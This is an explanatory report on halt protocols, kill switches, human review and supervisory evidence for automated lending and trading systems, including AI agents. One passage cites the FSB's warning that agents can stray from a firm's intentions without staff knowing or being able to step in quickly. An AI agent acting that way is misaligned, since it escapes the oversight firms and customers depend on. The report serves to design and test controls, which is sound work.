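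The FSB also wants firms to track overrides and investigate reviewers who approve everything, a habit known as rubber-stamping. The lender needs enough cases before it draws any conclusion. With a 1% error rate, even a perfect reviewer would have nothing to correct on 67% of days. But over 20 working days, that reviewer would see about eight mistakes, and the chance of seeing none is about 1 in 3,000. A month without a single override is therefore a reason to talk to the reviewer, unless the reviewer has been getting only the easy cases.

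Planted mistakes test reviewers more directly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends including known-wrong cases in reviewers' training. The lender could also add a few to the daily work, provided that no letters go out for those cases. If an underwriter catches 5 of 20, the lender has learned that its human review is missing most of the mistakes it is meant to catch.

Lenders also cannot know whether a refused applicant would have repaid. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, a field experiment in college admissions, avoids this problem by measuring only whether different scores lead to different decisions about the same person. A lender could give two groups of underwriters the same 50 files with different scores attached. If the group given lower scores refuses far more people, the underwriters are following the scores.

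Reviewers can also trust the system too little. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes a trade-off between automation bias and the opposite habit of doing everything oneself. An underwriter who redoes every case from the beginning takes the full 12 minutes on each, so the software saves the lender no time.

### Must a person approve everything an agent does?

AI agents make these problems worse because each task involves many actions. In *Agents of change*, a speech to a European Central Bank conference on June 30, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026) warned that the next technological surprise should not become a test of financial stability. She argued that existing frameworks were not designed with autonomous agents in mind, and that relying on a human in the loop for all the agents' actions is "unlikely to be realistic", as Seers reported for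 Reuters. She then said that "more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks may be needed", as quoted by the law firm Burges Salmon.

Her position has changed as the technology has developed. In 2024 she was still asking where the Bank should accept automated decisions and where there should be a human in the loop, according to Slaughter and May's *New winds blowing*. At that time, only a third of firms surveyed by the Bank and the FCA said they completely understood the AI they had implemented. Firms without that understanding are poorly placed to review the AI's output.

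A simple calculation supports Breeden. The FSB's draft notes that an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps and go wrong at any of them, according to The Asian Banker. If the lender's agent takes 200 steps to process a loan and a person needs ten seconds to check each one, the check takes 33 minutes, almost three times as long as an underwriter needs to decide the application without the agent.

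The Mills Review predicts that people in financial services will gradually move from doing tasks to setting boundaries, granting permissions and overseeing outcomes, according to TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*.

There are also good arguments for keeping people close to the decisions. The FSB warned in June that agents can stray from a firm's intentions without staff knowing or being able to step in quickly (The Standard, *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*). In its final guidance in October, the FSB went further than in the draft, calling for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses and clear triggers that require an agent to seek approval (Reuters, *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, 2026).

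The FSB also dropped its suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees" and warned that agents do not reason like people. Reviewers know from experience which mistakes a tired colleague makes, but an agent may make a mistake that no colleague would, such as paying the same loan 40 times because each attempt returned an error.

Lawyers writing on Mondaq observe that a firm's culture has often served as an unofficial early warning, because staff who feel responsible for a process speak up when something seems wrong. People who are remote from the decisions feel less responsible and are less likely to step in. The lawyers also cite a survey in which about 60% of financial services leaders worried that over-reliance on AI could weaken employees' critical thinking. A lender has a practical reason to share that worry, because its underwriters take over when the software stops. If they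 have not decided a difficult application for two years, they will be slow and unsure.

Current practice is still fairly cautious. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. These findings are compatible with Breeden's view, since firms may keep their agents' tasks short because they cannot supervise long ones.

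The two sides disagree less than the quotations suggest. Breeden objects to human approval of *all* actions, and the FSB asks for approval only where the risk is higher. Human approval best suits actions that are infrequent, large and hard to reverse. If 3% of the 8,400 loans the lender approves each day exceeded £50,000, reviewing those 252 would take between six and seven underwriters. The agent's other actions would need limits and a halt that works without anyone watching.

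Choosing the right cases for human review can matter more than a small difference in accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also describes a test of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, one system needed people to review 39.2% of its cases, while the other needed 29.6%. At the lender's volume, that difference is about 1,150 cases a day, or the work of 29 underwriters.

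### Using overrides to trigger a halt

Reviewers' corrections can also reveal faults that the lender's charts cannot. Suppose a coding error swaps some applicants' records, so that every hour the software refuses 20 people it should approve and approves 20 it should refuse. The refusal rate stays at 30%, so neither the hourly chart nor the cumulative sum raises an alarm.

Suppose underwriters recheck 300 randomly chosen refusals a day, spread over 24 hours. They normally overturn 3% of them, or one or two in every 50. The swapped records would raise that to about eight in 50. If the lender sets the trigger at six overturned refusals in a batch of 50, it gets a false alarm about every 45 days, and each batch has an 83% chance of revealing the fault. A batch takes four hours, which is slower than a check for missing data, but the lender would otherwise have to wait for complaints to reveal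 this fault.

The trigger depends on reviewers disagreeing with the software when it is wrong. If automation bias led the underwriters to uphold half of the wrong refusals, they would overturn about four in 50, and only one batch in five would set off the alarm. The underwriters should therefore decide these cases before they see the software's decision.

A sudden lack of overrides is also a warning. At the normal rate of 3%, there should almost never be a day when reviewers overturn none of the 300 refusals. If that happens, someone should check whether the reviewers have stopped reading or the sample is no longer random.

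Appeals and complaints cover cases that no underwriter sampled, but they arrive late. If applicants take three days to appeal, the software wrongly refuses 1,440 people before the first appeal comes in. The share of appeals that succeed is a better trigger for a halt than the number of appeals, because a newspaper article about the lender could double the number even if the software had no fault.

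A firm can respond with less than a full halt. The FSB's draft suggests firms define triggers for moving from one form of oversight to another, based on performance or users' requests. If six refusals in 50 are overturned, the lender could put a human back in the loop for refusals while engineers look for the cause. In this example the approvals are also suspect, so the lender should hold large payouts until it knows more.

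Reviewers also need a way to stop the system themselves. The lender lets any employee hold refusals for 30 minutes, but an underwriter will hesitate to do so if the firm counts completed cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overriding the system should not harm anyone's career under such a target. The same should apply to a hold, so the lender should exclude the time a hold takes from the underwriter's daily count.

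Even a willing reviewer may not see the pattern. If 60 underwriters split the 300 sampled refusals, each reviews five a day, and on average fewer than one of those would be wrong because of the swapped records. Each underwriter could correct an occasional error without suspecting a wider problem. The lender needs a shared record in which reviewers pick a reason for every override, so that 40 entries reading "wrong applicant's data" appear in one place.

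### When a halt floods the reviewers

A halt shifts decisions to human reviewers and can make their review worse. The lender's underwriters face five times as many applications as they can decide, and managers will want them to hurry. Nobody seems to have published an experiment measuring reviewers' accuracy in the hours after a halt, so a firm has to plan with its own estimates.

Suppose underwriters get 4% of cases wrong at their usual 40 a day, and 8% wrong if they rush through 60. The team's output rises from 2,400 decisions to 3,600, but its mistakes rise from 96 to 288. The missing payroll data adds wrongful refusals equal to 4% of decisions, which is less than the rushed underwriters' 8% error rate, so in this case a partial halt protects customers better than a full one.

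The lender can test the estimate in a drill by having underwriters review a day's worth of old cases at the faster pace and comparing the results with the original decisions. It should then set a maximum number of cases per person and keep to it during a halt. A second underwriter could recheck one case in 20. That would be 120 cases a day, which would occupy three underwriters working at the normal pace when the lender is most short of them.

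When a lender halts an automated system, it should remove the system's scores from the files. The scores may be wrong, and an underwriter with a long queue is especially likely to rely on them. If they stay in the files, people could end up carrying out the halted system's decisions by hand.

### The legal right to a human decision

Customers in Europe may have a legal right to human review, regardless of the firm's protocol. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the law's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

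A firm may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented or another law authorises them. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice widened the rule in December 2023 in a case against SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

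The ruling complicates the use of human review as a fallback. Suppose an EU lender halts its own software and asks underwriters to decide from a credit bureau's score. If they refuse everyone below a certain number without considering anything else, Article 22 may still apply to the score, even though a person signs each refusal. The underwriters need other evidence and time to weigh it.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law with looser rules. Since February 2026, firms have generally been free to make significant decisions by automated means alone, though stricter conditions remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. A firm must still tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement",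 so these rules still apply if a person merely rubber-stamps the decision. Faegre Drinker (2025) notes that UK data protection law also requires firms to give people meaningful information about the logic and likely consequences of automated decisions.

A halt does not satisfy a request for human review. Stopping the software may protect the next applicant, but nobody has yet looked at the case of the person who complained. If an underwriter properly considers an application still in the queue, however, the lender has not made a solely automated decision, so the right to human review of such a decision does not arise.

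A halt can delay reviews because the same underwriters handle both review requests and new applications. The GDPR generally gives a firm one month to tell a person what it has done about a request, and up to two more months if a complex request needs them. The lender takes four days to clear the queue after a one-day halt, which is well within the month. After a halt of a week or more, requests sent to the back of the queue would miss the one-month deadline, so the lender should reserve a few underwriters for them from the start.

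Telling customers about a fault can also increase the number of review requests. In the larger of the earlier payroll faults, 15% of applicants had no income data for eight hours, and the software refused 1,620 people, 420 of them wrongly. If the lender announced the fault and waited for requests, unaffected applicants would also ask for a review. If 30% of the 1,620 asked, the lender would have 486 cases to review and would still miss anyone wrongly refused who did not ask.

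Finding and approving the 420 first would make most of those requests unnecessary. The lender would have refused the other 180 people even if their income had been recorded. If the repaired software refuses them again, those are 180 new automated decisions, and each person can ask for a human review. Having an underwriter consider these cases the first time would save the lender from doing the work twice.

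## What makes a protocol credible to a supervisor?

Supervisors are rarely present when a firm halts a system, so they have to judge the protocol from records, interviews and tests. A firm with a working switch can still fail to persuade its supervisor if it cannot show when it last used the switch and how long the halt took.

The best-known figures on readiness come from Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), a survey of 230 US banking professionals in April 2026. When asked which of four areas of AI incident response their institution was least prepared for, 87 respondents (37.83%) chose regulatory reporting of AI failures and 79 (34.35%) chose kill-switch protocols. The other 64 chose compensating customers or preparing for attacks.

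The American Banker headline that 72% of banks lack kill switches and failure reporting combines the 34% of respondents who chose kill switches as the weakest area with a larger group who chose reporting. Everyone had to pick a weakest area, so the 34% could include banks with a well-tested switch whose other arrangements were better still, and leave out banks with no switch whose reporting was even worse. The share of banks without a kill switch could therefore be well above or well below 34%. The respondents were individuals, many of them in credit risk or regulatory reporting, and some may know little about the switch their engineers would use.

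In its press release, Wolters Kluwer (2026) also misread its own survey question, taking the 34.35% to mean that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place". The company sells compliance services, so it benefits when banks feel unprepared. The answers still suggest that stopping and reporting are relative weak spots, because each of the four areas would have drawn about a quarter of the answers if banks were equally weak in all of them. A more useful question would have been when each bank last halted a live system and how many minutes it took.

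### What examiners ask for

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, now ask about kill switches in routine examinations, according to *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use when inspecting AI, as reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

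The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (bulletin, November 4, 2026) introduced a framework for the agency's own examiners. "Super intelligence" is the OCC's new term for AI, following a recent executive order. The framework is mainly relevant to generative AI and agents, which the April guidance on model risk left out. Two of its six headings matter most for a halt. "Resilience" is a bank's ability to contain a failure and recover while critical work continues, and "assurance" is evidence that controls still work, such as tests, documents and internal audits.

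Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks. A bank therefore cannot breach it, but an examiner who works from it will probably ask for evidence under each of its headings.

The OCC suggests judging risk by what a failure could cause rather than by how advanced the technology is. A simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The hypothetical lender should keep a full file on the software that refuses applicants and pays out loans, but perhaps only a few lines on a tool that summarises meetings.

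### A file that a supervisor can test

Trading again offers a good model. In a supervisory statement on algorithmic trading, the PRA (2018) expects firms to document how trading stops and restarts, who may restart it, what to consider before stopping or restarting it, and what happens to outstanding orders. Firms should also test the kill switch periodically and measure how fast it works. At least once a year, staff who did not develop the algorithms should review the documents, which the PRA can ask to see.

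The PRA also expects an inventory of risk controls. For each control, the firm records the current setting, how far staff can change it without permission, who can authorise a larger change, and which other controls it depends on. Such an entry would have given Citigroup a better chance of noticing the threshold it raised in March 2020 and did not review for more than two years.

The statement does not apply to lending, but the lender can use similar headings. Each entry should be specific enough for an outsider to check, which a claim of "robust monitoring" is not. If the entry sets a trigger of five applications without an income, an examiner can test it by watching the lender send five.

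| Item | The lender's entry on December 1, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Scope | Software that decides 12,000 loan applications a day; excludes repayments and debt collection |
| Ways in | Website, brokers' link, overnight file |
| Ways out | Letter printer, email, text messages, payment system |
| Automatic triggers | Five applications without an income in 20 minutes: hold refusals. More than 450 payouts in an hour: stop payments |
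| Human trigger | Cumulative sum of refusals above 22: person on call decides within 10 minutes, or software holds refusals |
| Reasons | A healthy feed sets off the income trigger about once in 18 months. Usual payouts are 350 an hour. The cumulative sum gives a false alarm about every 15 days |
| Authority to halt | Owner, two deputies on call, and named staff in risk and compliance, each acting alone; any employee can hold refusals for 30 minutes |
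| Stopping sequence | One command closes the gateway and all exits, revokes credentials, freezes queues and disables failover; staff then save the system's state and check the payment system's count |
| Fallback | 60 underwriters deciding 2,400 applications a day; full halt of 12 hours at most, so that nobody waits more than two days; payouts of checked loans resume within five hours |
| Restart | Cause found, or a control that works whatever the cause; old cases rerun; two signatures, one from the risk department; return in stages |
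| Drills | Eight in 12 months; from alarm to last decision out, median 9 minutes, slowest 41 |
| Changes | September 14: text messages added. September 16: block extended to text messages and retested |
| Known weaknesses | No way to recall letters that have left the building. Wrong night number for the print contractor on November 15, since corrected; next night drill on December 13 |

An examiner can use the reasons to challenge the thresholds. With 500 applications an hour and a 70% approval rate, the lender approves about 350 an hour, and that number usually varies by about 10 by chance. A limit of 450 payouts an hour is therefore very unlikely to stop a healthy system. A limit of 360 would have stopped payments several times a day when nothing was wrong.

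Firms will be tempted to leave out the last row, but an examiner who calls the print contractor at night and finds that the number doesn't work will reasonably doubt the other entries too.

### From a desk exercise to a live halt

The tests differ in cost and in what they prove.

| Test | What the lender does | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk exercise | Staff talk through an imagined fault | People know their roles | Whether any switch works |
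| Call-out test | Someone rings the people on call without warning | Someone answers | Whether they would decide well |
| Halt on a test system | Engineers stop a copy of the software | The commands work together | Whether the live system matches the copy |
| Planted cases | Staff send invented applications through the live system | Monitoring notices the fault and the exits close | How the halt copes with a large fault |
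| Timed live halt | Staff stop the live software for ten minutes | Live connections and suppliers respond | How people behave when the cause is unclear |

A desk exercise takes an hour or two. The organiser might announce that it is 11 p.m., the refusal chart has triggered an alarm and the owner is on a flight. Ten minutes later, the organiser might add that the print contractor has stopped answering the phone. The exercise may reveal that two people each expect the other to tell the supervisor. It can also cover failures that nobody would stage for real, such as losing the login service and the payment system on the same night.

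The lender can measure more by planting cases. It could invent ten applicants who all live at its own office and submit their applications over 20 minutes with the income missing. The software should start holding refusals after the fifth application. If a refusal letter for a later one arrives at the office, the shutdown failed to block every route by which refusals go out. Since the lender knows when it submitted the first planted application, it can measure the full time to halt, including how long its monitoring took to detect the problem. It has to keep a list of the invented applicants so that it can exclude them from its statistics and from anything it sends to a credit bureau.

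A timed live halt tests the actual connections, so it can reveal problems that a test on a copy of the software cannot, such as an expired live credential or a change to a supplier's system. If the lender stops its software for ten minutes at 4 a.m. on a Sunday, about 83 applications have to wait. Staff check the payment system's own count to confirm that the payouts stopped, then practise the restart with both signatures.

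### Reporting the times

Suppose the lender ran these eight drills over the year. The times are in minutes.

| When | Alarm to order | Order to last decision out | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tuesday, 10 a.m. | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Thursday, 2 p.m. | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Monday, 11 a.m. | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Wednesday, 4 p.m. | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Friday, 9 p.m. | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Saturday, 1 p.m. | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Bank holiday, 7 a.m. | 15 | 7 | 22 |
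| Sunday, 3 a.m. | 24 | 17 | 41 |

The average shutdown time is about 14 minutes and the median is 9, but the supervisor also needs the slowest time and the reason for it. The slowest shutdown, on a Sunday, took 41 minutes because nobody answered for over 20 minutes and the engineers then had the wrong number for the print contractor. The lender's software decides about 340 applications in that time.

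If the lender had run drills only in office hours, it would have reported an average of about 7 minutes. Outside office hours the average was 21.5 minutes, and those hours make up 76% of the week. Weighting the two averages by hours gives about 18 minutes, a fairer estimate for a fault that could start at any time.

The results also cast doubt on the lender's assumption that calling two deputies at once would leave about one alarm in a hundred unanswered after ten minutes. The alarm went unanswered that long in two of the eight drills, which has a probability of less than 0.3% if the assumption is right. The deputies probably miss calls for the same reasons, such as being asleep at 3 a.m. In both of those drills, the automatic hold on refusals started after ten minutes, but approvals and payouts carried on.

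These drills begin with the alarm, so their times leave out detection. The lender should report the detection times from its planted cases alongside the drill times, and should call a figure its "time to halt" only if the clock started when the fault did. It should also keep failed drills in the record. If staff give up after an hour without stopping the software, the entry should read "more than 60 minutes", since deleting it would remove the worst result.

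Eight drills are a small sample. Even if one halt in ten took more than an hour, the lender would have a 43% chance of finishing all eight within the hour. It would need 29 drills without such a delay to bring that chance below 5%. That many live halts a year would be excessive, but most of the delay in the slow drills came from people not answering, which the lender can test separately. A weekly call-out test takes little effort and gives 52 results a year.

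### Independent checks, logs and retests

The people who built the switch should not be the only ones to test it. The PRA expects the testing team to be competent, to have had no part in writing the code, and to record any important differences between the test system and the live one. At a small lender, the internal auditor could choose the date of a drill without telling the people on call, and time the shutdown.

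The auditor also needs a log that nobody can quietly rewrite. Suppose the person on call ordered a halt at 3:24 a.m. and later changes the entry to 3:04. One defence is to store the log on a medium that does not allow changes. Another is to link the entries with a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a text and that changes completely if anyone alters a single character:

**Code for this entry = hash of (this entry + code for the previous entry)**

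Changing the 3:24 entry changes its code, so it no longer matches the code recorded in the next entry. Someone with full control of the log could recalculate every later code, so the lender should send the latest code to its outside auditor each day. The auditor can then detect any change to entries made before the code was sent.

A secure log can still be wrong if someone typed the wrong time. An examiner should therefore compare the log with records from other systems, such as the telephone company's list of calls and the payment system's count.

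Test results also go out of date when the system changes. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) lists changes after which it is good practice to consider retesting, including new decision rules, different alert thresholds, a replacement data feed and a retrained model. Firms must approve and record every material change, with the time it was made.

ESMA also warns that small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose the lender relaxes its lending criteria slightly each month, never by enough to seem to justify a retest. After a year, its software refuses 27% of applicants, or 135 an hour, instead of 30%. A fault that adds 20 wrongful refusals an hour now brings the total to 155. The chart still subtracts 160 from each hour's total, so its cumulative sum falls by 5 in a typical faulty hour and raises an alarm only by chance.

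The timing of a retest also matters. According to the lender's file, it began sending text messages on September 14 but did not extend the block to them until September 16. It should have extended and tested the block before connecting the text-message service.

### The yearly self-assessment

Firms that trade by algorithm in the EU and the UK must check their own arrangements every year. Under Article 9 of RTS 6, formally the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), the risk management function writes a validation report and tells compliance staff about any deficiencies. Internal auditors, if the firm has them, audit the report, and senior management approves it. The firm must then correct the deficiencies. ESMA wants the assessment to state, with reasons, whether the firm complies with each article of RTS 6.

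Article 10 adds a stress test in which the firm has to show that its systems and controls, including the kill function, can withstand twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. This test is sensible for any switch because a faulty system may produce far more work than usual. For example, the lender could order a halt while a test copy of its software handles 1,000 applications an hour.

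The FCA used these self-assessments to inspect ten firms that trade with their own money. Its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found that the assessments had improved since its previous review in 2018, and that all ten firms had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market. The weaknesses were mostly in governance and records. Some firms had skipped parts of RTS 6, such as outsourced IT. Some had out-of-date policies, or had not documented who was responsible for a control. Some inventories did not name the people approved to operate an algorithm, which would slow down anyone trying to reach them in an emergency.

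Some firms tested their algorithms without a formal written procedure. They may have been able to control their systems, but the lack of a written procedure made this hard to prove. The FCA gave every firm individual feedback and required some to attest formally that they would meet the requirements. It published no findings on how well the firms' kill switches worked.

### Controls that existed only on paper

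Supervisors have punished firms whose controls looked adequate on paper but did little in practice. In 2016 Merrill Lynch agreed to pay the SEC $12.5 million for breaking the market access rule. The broker limited the size of orders, but set some limits far too high to be useful. In one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, it allowed a single order of 5 million shares, or about 63 days' trading. An inventory that recorded only that the broker had an order size limit would have been accurate but would not have revealed this problem. The SEC linked the weak controls to at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014.

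Written assurances can be weak evidence. In April 2018 the UK bank TSB moved its customers to a new IT platform, and many of them could not use their accounts properly for weeks. TSB had tested the performance of only one of the platform's two data centres. Its IT supplier had confirmed in writing that it was ready, but part of the confirmation described what the supplier's contractors expected to do. The FCA and the PRA fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620, partly because he had relied on the confirmation without checking it well enough.

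A lender that accepts a vendor's letter saying "we can stop the service within 15 minutes" is relying on the same kind of evidence as in these two cases, though neither was about a kill switch. The lender should make the vendor take part in a timed drill.

### Telling the supervisor in time

The deadlines for reporting an incident are short, and they start while staff are still dealing with the fault.

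DORA, the EU's law on IT failures in finance, requires three reports on a major incident. The firm must send the first within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. If the firm classifies the incident as major only after those 24 hours, it has four hours from that classification. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the first, and a final report within a month of the latest intermediate one.

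Suppose DORA covers the lender, and the larger payroll fault is discovered at 11 p.m. on a Monday, after eight hours. The software has wrongly refused 420 people. The lender first has to decide whether the incident is major. If the loan software supports a critical function, the incident is major if it reaches two of DORA's thresholds. One is a cost of more than €100,000, and at £1,000 for each wrongful refusal the lender expects to lose £420,000. Another is a loss of data that harms the business, and the missing incomes should qualify. A third is an effect on more than 10% of the clients who use the service. The 420 people are 10.5% of the 4,000 who applied during the fault, but it is debatable whether rejected applicants are clients. The lender does not need to settle that question, because the incident already meets the other two thresholds.

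If the lender classifies the incident as major at 2 a.m. on Tuesday, its first report is due by 6 a.m. If it sends that report at 5 a.m., the intermediate report is due by 5 a.m. on Friday. The first report needs only basic facts, such as when the lender detected the incident, what happened and which thresholds the incident reached, while the final report explains the cause.

A firm may be tempted to delay classification because the four-hour clock starts then, although the 24-hour limit restricts how much time it can gain. The lender should set its own deadline for classification, perhaps two hours after the halt, and assign the job to someone who is not running the halt. Its drills should include writing the first report, since filling in a form that nobody has seen before can easily take an hour.

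Reporting deadlines elsewhere vary widely. MAS requires banks in Singapore to report a serious system malfunction within an hour of discovering it, and to send an analysis of the cause within 14 days. US banks have 36 hours to report a serious computer-security incident after determining that one has occurred. Under its general rule, the FCA requires firms to tell it immediately about anything that could seriously harm customers by affecting the firm's ability to serve them.

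The first three rules may not cover model drift, because they concern failures of IT systems and data. The FCA's rule depends on harm to customers, so it is more likely to cover a model that slowly gets worse while the system running it works normally. A firm that reports only "IT incidents" could therefore miss a duty to report a faulty model.

### Do live drills cause outages?

Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former technology executive at Bank of America, told American Banker, "A kill switch you haven't tested in production isn't a control." "Production" means the live system, so the obvious objection is that the test could bring down the bank's own services.

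Checking a system can shut it down. In October 2021 Facebook's engineers ran a command to check the capacity of the network that links its data centres. A tool that should have blocked the command had a bug, so the command disconnected all the data centres, and Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were down for about six hours. But Facebook's experience also supports drills. Its engineers had never rehearsed losing the whole network, but they had often rehearsed other large failures, and they credited this practice with helping them bring the services back safely.

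RTS 6 guards against the risk by forbidding the yearly stress tests from affecting live trading. The PRA expects firms to test how quickly their kill switches work but does not require them to do so in live trading. Chabria's rule is therefore stricter than what these supervisors ask for, and too strict for some systems. A bank should not switch off its fraud screening for practice while it is processing payments. It can instead halt a test copy and send planted cases through the live system to check that the alarms work.

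For most other systems, the firm can limit the damage a test might do. The lender could start by halting one product for two minutes, at a quiet hour, with engineers ready to reverse the halt. A needless halt from 11 p.m. to 8 a.m. would cost it £20,000, so ten minutes should cost about £370 if the cost rises evenly with time. If a short test halt causes an outage, a halt during a real fault would probably have caused a worse one.

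### Does a file reward paperwork?

A firm can produce excellent documentation without being able to stop its automated systems. Consultants can write the documentation in a few weeks, and staff may spend time updating it that they could have spent on drills. Merrill Lynch and TSB both had documents that gave a false impression of control.

A better remedy than abolishing the file is to keep it short and fill it with entries that a check could prove wrong. Without a file, a supervisor would have to rely on what managers say, and the FCA's review also found firms that did the testing but could not show it properly. An examiner can pick a few entries at random and check them. For the lender, the examiner might phone the person on call, ask to see the log of the slowest drill, and request a two-minute hold on refusals that afternoon.

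Supervisors can also discourage honest testing. If they criticise the lender for its 41-minute drill, it will run all of next year's drills on Tuesday mornings and report a slowest time of nine minutes. Supervisors should be more concerned about a firm that has never recorded a slow drill, or one that recorded the same wrong telephone number two years running.

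## What if the order to stop comes from outside the firm?

A supplier can stop a firm's automated systems by withdrawing a model, an authority can do so by stopping trading across a market, and a government can shut down the computers they run on. The firm has no say in when the halt begins, how much it covers or how long it lasts, but it still has to deal with decisions already in progress, start a fallback and meet its legal deadlines.

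### When a supplier withdraws a model

On Friday, June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so the order led to a global shutdown, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and announced within hours that it had complied, according to RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026).

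On June 26 the department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to a small set of approved organisations, according to Stratfor, which analyses geopolitical risk. Both models returned on July 1, 19 days after the order, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

Customers could hardly have anticipated the order, because the department issued it in an "is informed" letter, a type of notice the government does not publish. Such letters are not new, but Just Security, a law and policy journal, calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. A contract requiring 90 days' notice of a withdrawal would not have helped, because Anthropic itself had only hours' notice.

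No bank or insurer appears to have published an account of what it did during those 19 days. An anonymous industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) expected customers abroad to find it harder to commit to US-made AI. That prediction about sales doesn't show how existing customers coped.

Suppose the invented lender's loan software had used one of the two models to read payslips. The order arrived at 10:21 p.m. London time. If the model had stopped at midnight and nobody had acted until 9 a.m. on Monday, 28,500 applications would have been waiting. After 19 days, even with all 60 underwriters working, the queue would have reached 182,400, and the last applicant in it would have waited 76 days.

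The lender's protocol allows a full halt of 12 hours. Underwriters are a reasonable fallback for a fault that engineers can repair overnight, but not for a model that may stay off permanently. The lender needs a fallback that can handle the full volume for any model it does not control.

The software also has to treat a missing answer from a supplier as no decision. The lender's software once read an empty income field as zero, and it could similarly read a missing answer as a refusal. The withdrawal would then produce 12,000 refusals a day.

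Once the model is withdrawn, the lender can no longer rerun old cases through it to check a disputed refusal. The lender should therefore store each payslip and the model's output for it while the model still works.

### Why a second supplier may not help

A second supplier protects the lender from a failure at one company, but the same government can restrict both. On June 26 OpenAI said it would initially offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the US government. Stratfor attributes this to pressure from the administration. The restriction applied to a new release, so a lender using an older OpenAI model would probably have kept access to it. But a lender outside the US should not count two American suppliers as fully independent.

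The two suppliers may also run their models in the same cloud. Suppose each is unavailable 0.1% of the time, or nearly nine hours a year. Both would be down at once for about 30 seconds a year if their failures were unrelated, but for more than four hours if half of each supplier's downtime came from a shared cloud. The lender should ask each supplier which cloud company and region it uses, and whether it resells another company's model.

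A second model may be available but decide differently from the first. Suppose it refuses 34% of the lender's applicants, compared with 30% for the first model. That is 170 refusals an hour, the level the lender's cumulative-sum chart is designed to detect. About three hours after the switch, the chart would raise an alarm about the second model.

Matching refusal rates can also hide differences. If both models refused 30% of applicants but disagreed about 6% of them, the second would refuse 360 people a day whom the first would have approved, and approve 360 whom the first would have refused. The chart would show nothing unusual.

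The lender can measure this in advance by running the second model on 2% of applications, or 240 a day, without letting its decisions take effect. At that rate of disagreement, the models would differ on about 14 applications a day, which one underwriter could review in under three hours. The lender would also learn the second model's normal refusal rate and could adjust its charts before a switch.

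The lender could also download a model and run it on its own servers, where a supplier cannot switch it off remotely. In her June speech, Breeden estimated that open-source models may be only four to eight months behind the most advanced closed ones. She was warning about cyberattacks, but a gap that small would make little difference for reading payslips.

### What the Bank of England has suggested

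A market authority can stop a firm whose own systems are working properly. US stock exchanges have circuit breakers that respond to price falls, whatever the cause. They normally pause all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, pause it again at 13%, and close the market for the day at 20%.

Breeden raised the possibility of something similar for AI, but news reports made it sound closer to happening than it is. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* describes the Bank as exploring such switches, and Seers (2026) lists them among measures under consideration.

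In the speech, Breeden describes experiments with simulated markets, which the Bank is running with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements. The experiments are meant to show which design features could make AI agents trade in the same direction. The work could also examine whether markets need a safeguard, similar to a circuit breaker, that would restrict or halt all trading if faulty AI models caused a crash. Another possibility is to build public policy goals into the agents' objectives. Breeden does not propose a rule or a threshold, or suggest who would order the stop.

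A switch that stopped only AI agents would be harder to build than a circuit breaker, because someone would have to identify the agents' orders. Article 12 of RTS 6 already requires firms to trace each order to its algorithm, so trading firms in the EU and the UK should have the necessary records.

A market-wide halt could interrupt a trading firm halfway through a linked trade. Its agent might have bought £10 million of shares but not yet sold the futures that would protect the firm if prices fell. The firm's protocol should name someone to manage the exposed position, and keep the agent off after the market reopens until that person has checked its orders. Otherwise, the agent may resend orders at prices from before the halt.

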